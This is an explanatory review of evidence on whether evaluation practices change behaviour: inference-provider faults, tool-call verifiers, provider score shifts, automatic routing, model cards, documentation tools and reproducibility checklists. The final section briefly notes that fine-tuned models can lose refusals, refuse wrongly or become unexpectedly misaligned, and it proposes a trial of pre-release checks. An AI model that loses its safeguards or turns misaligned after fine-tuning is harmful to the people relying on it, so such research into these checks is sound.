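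Jose still defends the claim that models make some use of illegible reasoning. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 53% when Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold. In another experiment, with 100 replies to each of 100 questions, legibility had little overall correlation with correctness. nostalgebraist didn't repeat either experiment, and agrees that the rerun leaves this claim open, since illegible reasoning could be less useful than clear reasoning but still better than stopping early. Jose also thinks the results for Qwen depend less on the provider, but isn't confident about this.

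### What the logs revealed

nostalgebraist could make this diagnosis because Jose had published the code, settings, replies and scores. The configuration file listed two providers, Targon and Nebius, and the saved responses showed that Targon had handled every request. The file also corrected a mistaken impression. Jose remembered finding illegible reasoning after excluding providers that OpenRouter marked as quantized, but the configuration had requested Targon's FP8 version. Novita also used FP8, so the number format alone doesn't explain the difference.

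The repository contained three R1 runs on GPQA but didn't record which one the paper had used, so nostalgebraist had to work it out by matching the runs' averages with the published ones. Even then, some of the paper's percentages didn't match any of the runs. One run had no record of the provider. If the paper had used that run, nobody could have traced the nonsense to Targon from the files.

The logs also didn't include the chat template, engine version or internal decoding settings, which were all on Targon's servers, so what Targon did wrong is still unknown.

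Faults like this may be common. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* names bugs and instabilities at providers as the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models. If that is right, researchers who study a model soon after its release benefit most from recording which provider they used and checking that provider's accuracy.

### Fixes that followed a test

The clearest example of a test leading to a fix is Kimi K2. After Moonshot's verifier exposed the missing tool calls, the vLLM contributor built the prompts outside vLLM and sent them directly to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that vLLM's handling of the template had caused them. Moonshot then updated the model's files on Hugging Face, and the contributor proposed changes to vLLM.

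In vLLM's reported rerun, more than four times as many tool calls succeeded after the repairs. But schema accuracy, the share of attempted calls in the right format, fell from 88% to 76%, because the model attempted 1,325 calls instead of 248. Anyone who tracked only schema accuracy would have concluded that the repairs made tool calling worse.

Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* describes fixes the provider made when it launched Kimi K2.5. The model occasionally ended its reply mid-reasoning, before calling a tool, so Fireworks consulted Moonshot and then blocked the end marker during reasoning. It also removed empty reasoning fields from earlier messages, because the template had been adding them to the prompt as the word "none". During the launch, an overloaded gateway returned empty replies marked as successful, so customers' software didn't retry. Fireworks changed these replies to errors.

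Fireworks also ran Moonshot's verifier and reports that it matched the official service, but it doesn't credit the verifier with finding these faults. It may have found them through other tests or customer complaints. Fireworks also rejected the verifier's rule that providers must refuse any temperature other than the required one. It uses the recommended value by default and lets customers change it. A public test can therefore influence a provider even if the provider doesn't follow all of its rules.

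### Provider scores after public comparisons

The gpt-oss-120b results suggest how quickly scores can change after a public comparison. OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025, and Artificial Analysis had results from several providers by 11 August. Willison recorded those scores and the updated ones from 20 August. The table shows the median AIME scores that changed or were below 93.3%. Six other providers scored 93.3% both times.

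| Provider | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | – |

Azure and Groq improved, while Amazon's score fell by the equivalent of one problem out of 30. Excluding CompactifAI, the gap between the best and worst providers was 13.3 points in both charts. CompactifAI appeared only in the earlier chart, where including it widened the gap to 56.6 points.

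The timing suggests that the public comparison prompted Microsoft to fix Azure's reasoning-effort fault, but Microsoft might have upgraded its software soon anyway.

Clark (2025), writing for OpenRouter in *Provider Variance*, explains such improvements differently. Clark reports that the spread had narrowed considerably by September and attributes this to providers' normal tuning after a launch. OpenRouter had seen the same pattern with R1 and Kimi K2. Li and colleagues also found that several hosted models got faster at replying between their first and last observed weeks. This suggests that providers keep adjusting their systems after launch, but it doesn't show that answers improved.

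Both explanations could be true. Telling them apart would require a comparison group, such as providers whose scores an evaluator had measured but not yet published. If providers with published scores improved faster than that group, publicity would be a likely reason.

The Kimi results are even harder to interpret. In an earlier comparison of Kimi K2-0905 providers, Moonshot AI gave each a similarity score based on its overall totals. AtlasCloud scored 48.9%, Chutes 49.1%, Nebius 70.5% and Groq 89.4%. By 15 November 2025, Moonshot AI was using F1, which compares the decision to call a tool on each request. On that measure, AtlasCloud and Chutes met the 80% threshold, while Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%.

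The two scores measure different things, and Moonshot had also changed the test requests, so these figures don't establish that two providers improved greatly and two got much worse. Some of the earlier requests contained malformed tool-call identifiers that could lead the model to produce calls the software couldn't read. Moonshot corrected these identifiers in the newer version, so a provider could have scored better without changing anything.

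The blogger smitchaudhary suspects that public testing contributed to recent improvements among Kimi providers. In the announcement of its current verifier, Kimi also argues that a public leaderboard encourages providers to prioritise accuracy. Both views are plausible, but neither source includes scores from the same test before and after publication.

### Routing requests by test results

A router can use test results to choose between providers without waiting for them to improve. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) describes how OpenRouter began doing this in March 2026 for requests that include tools. About every five minutes, it compares each provider of a model with the others on speed, tool-call errors and benchmark scores, and moves unusually poor performers to the back of the queue.

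Under the new system, the tool-call error rate fell by 88% for GLM-5 and 80% for GLM-4.7, from roughly 8% to about 1%. For gpt-oss-120b, it fell from 5.6% to 3.5%. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate fell by 16%, and its score on a test of airline customer service rose from 69% to 74%.

This is the most direct evidence that testing providers can help users, although OpenRouter was evaluating its own product. The figures cover only about two days and compare the new system with the old one at different times, so some of the change could be due to differences in the requests or to repairs by providers. OpenRouter could rule out these explanations by randomly assigning requests to the old and new systems during the same period.

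An error here means a call with an invalid format, a tool that doesn't exist or arguments that don't fit the tool. A call can pass all three checks and still book the wrong flight, so the airline test comes closer to measuring what users care about.

The improvement also came from automatic routing, so it doesn't show that people would choose well from the same results. They might look at the wrong information. For example, Oliva reports no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool calls and more often blames failures on the software that parses the calls. A customer who chose a provider by its number format could easily have missed the actual problem.

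### Model cards and downloads

Liang and colleagues tested whether better model cards affect how often people download a model. A Hugging Face employee, who was also an author of the paper, wrote cards for 42 models. These models were among the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. The researchers then randomly drew 92 control models from those that met the same conditions.

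The paper describes the 42 models as a sample, but it doesn't say that the models given cards were chosen at random from those eligible. The two groups may therefore have differed in ways that affected later downloads.

The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, in the weeks of 7 and 14 November 2022. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, relative to each model's earlier average. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group with new cards:

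effect = (new cards after − new cards before) − (controls after − controls before)

This removes any change that affects both groups equally, such as general growth in the site's traffic.

In the first batch (26 models), downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the controls, so the estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points. In the second batch (16 models), downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). Downloads of the controls didn't change significantly, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.01). The 29.0% doesn't subtract the change in the control group, so it isn't the effect of the cards.

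Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why the batches differed, although Liang and colleagues suggest it may have hidden an effect in the first. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular could account for much of the rise. The researchers call for larger, randomised studies.

Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that people were using the models better. Automated software accounts for some downloads, and a longer card may make a model easier to find. A good card could also reduce downloads, because people could learn from it that the model doesn't suit their task.

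In a larger study, *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,909 Hugging Face models and found that popular models had longer cards. The median card had 451 words among the 10% of models with the most downloads and 234 among the bottom 80%. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub.

The groups overlapped a lot in card length. Wu and colleagues report an effect size of 0.296, which they class as small. It means that a randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen model from the other group about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Entering test results in the card's structured fields made a negligible difference.

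These are correlations from data collected on a single day, so they can't establish that a longer card would make a model more popular. A well-known laboratory can attract many users and also have the resources to write good documentation, and developers may expand a card after the model becomes popular. The sample also excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed about 93% of those that had met the earlier conditions, so the study describes only the more popular models.

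A more useful experiment would give people either an ordinary model card or one with a complete inference protocol, and ask them to reproduce a published score. If 50% succeeded with the ordinary card and 70% with the complete protocol, a trial with about 93 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Reminders and checklists

Model cards can help only if developers write them properly, and reminders might encourage this. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) tested DocML, a tool that works inside the notebooks where data scientists write code. It displays the standard model card sections, explains what belongs in each, and warns users about empty ones before they export the card. It also links sections of the card to the code they describe.

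The researchers randomly divided 16 participants into two equal groups, one with DocML and one without. Both groups learned about the model card proposal beforehand. Each participant then received a notebook and an incomplete model card that contradicted the code in three places. Without being told about the contradictions, participants spent about 40 minutes choosing, changing and documenting models.

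Three of the eight people with DocML added information about ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity data, while nobody without it did. This is promising, but a difference at least this large in DocML's favour would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The tool didn't help people correct the card. Together, participants with DocML fixed 9 of the 24 contradictions they saw, and those without it fixed 10.

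Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a short laboratory study can't properly test a reminder, because both groups had just heard about model cards. Participants also had to learn a new tool under time pressure. The results suggest that showing people a list of topics may lead them to cover more topics without making what they write more accurate. One wrong inference setting can change a score, so software that compares the card with the code would probably be more useful for an inference protocol than a reminder.

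Conferences have tried checklists on a much larger scale. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, as part of a programme Pineau and colleagues later described, and the main language-processing conferences adopted their own in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed more than 10,000 responses to the language-processing checklist and found that authors reported hyperparameters (training settings) and summary statistics more often after its introduction.

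That was also a before-and-after comparison, and researchers' habits were changing for other reasons at the time. The checklists did not solve the problem for inference settings. In the survey by Pape and colleagues, about one in five conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open-weight models neither linked to usable code nor named the inference engine.

### Checks after fine-tuning

The evidence on whether these practices change people's decisions is weakest for checks after fine-tuning. Experiments on fine-tuned models show that testing can reveal lost refusals, wrong refusals and unexpected misalignment, but none compares people who run these tests with people who don't. They therefore can't show how often someone who finds a problem retrains the model or releases it anyway. The studies of compressed models have the same limitation.

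A controlled trial would be feasible. Researchers could give several teams the same checkpoint and training data, then randomly choose half of them to run a fixed set of tests before release. An outside evaluator would test every team's final model on new requests. The researchers would also count the models each group withheld, since withholding its worst models could make a group appear safer. The trial should also record how long the tests took, since a small team might accept an hour's delay but skip a check that takes a week.
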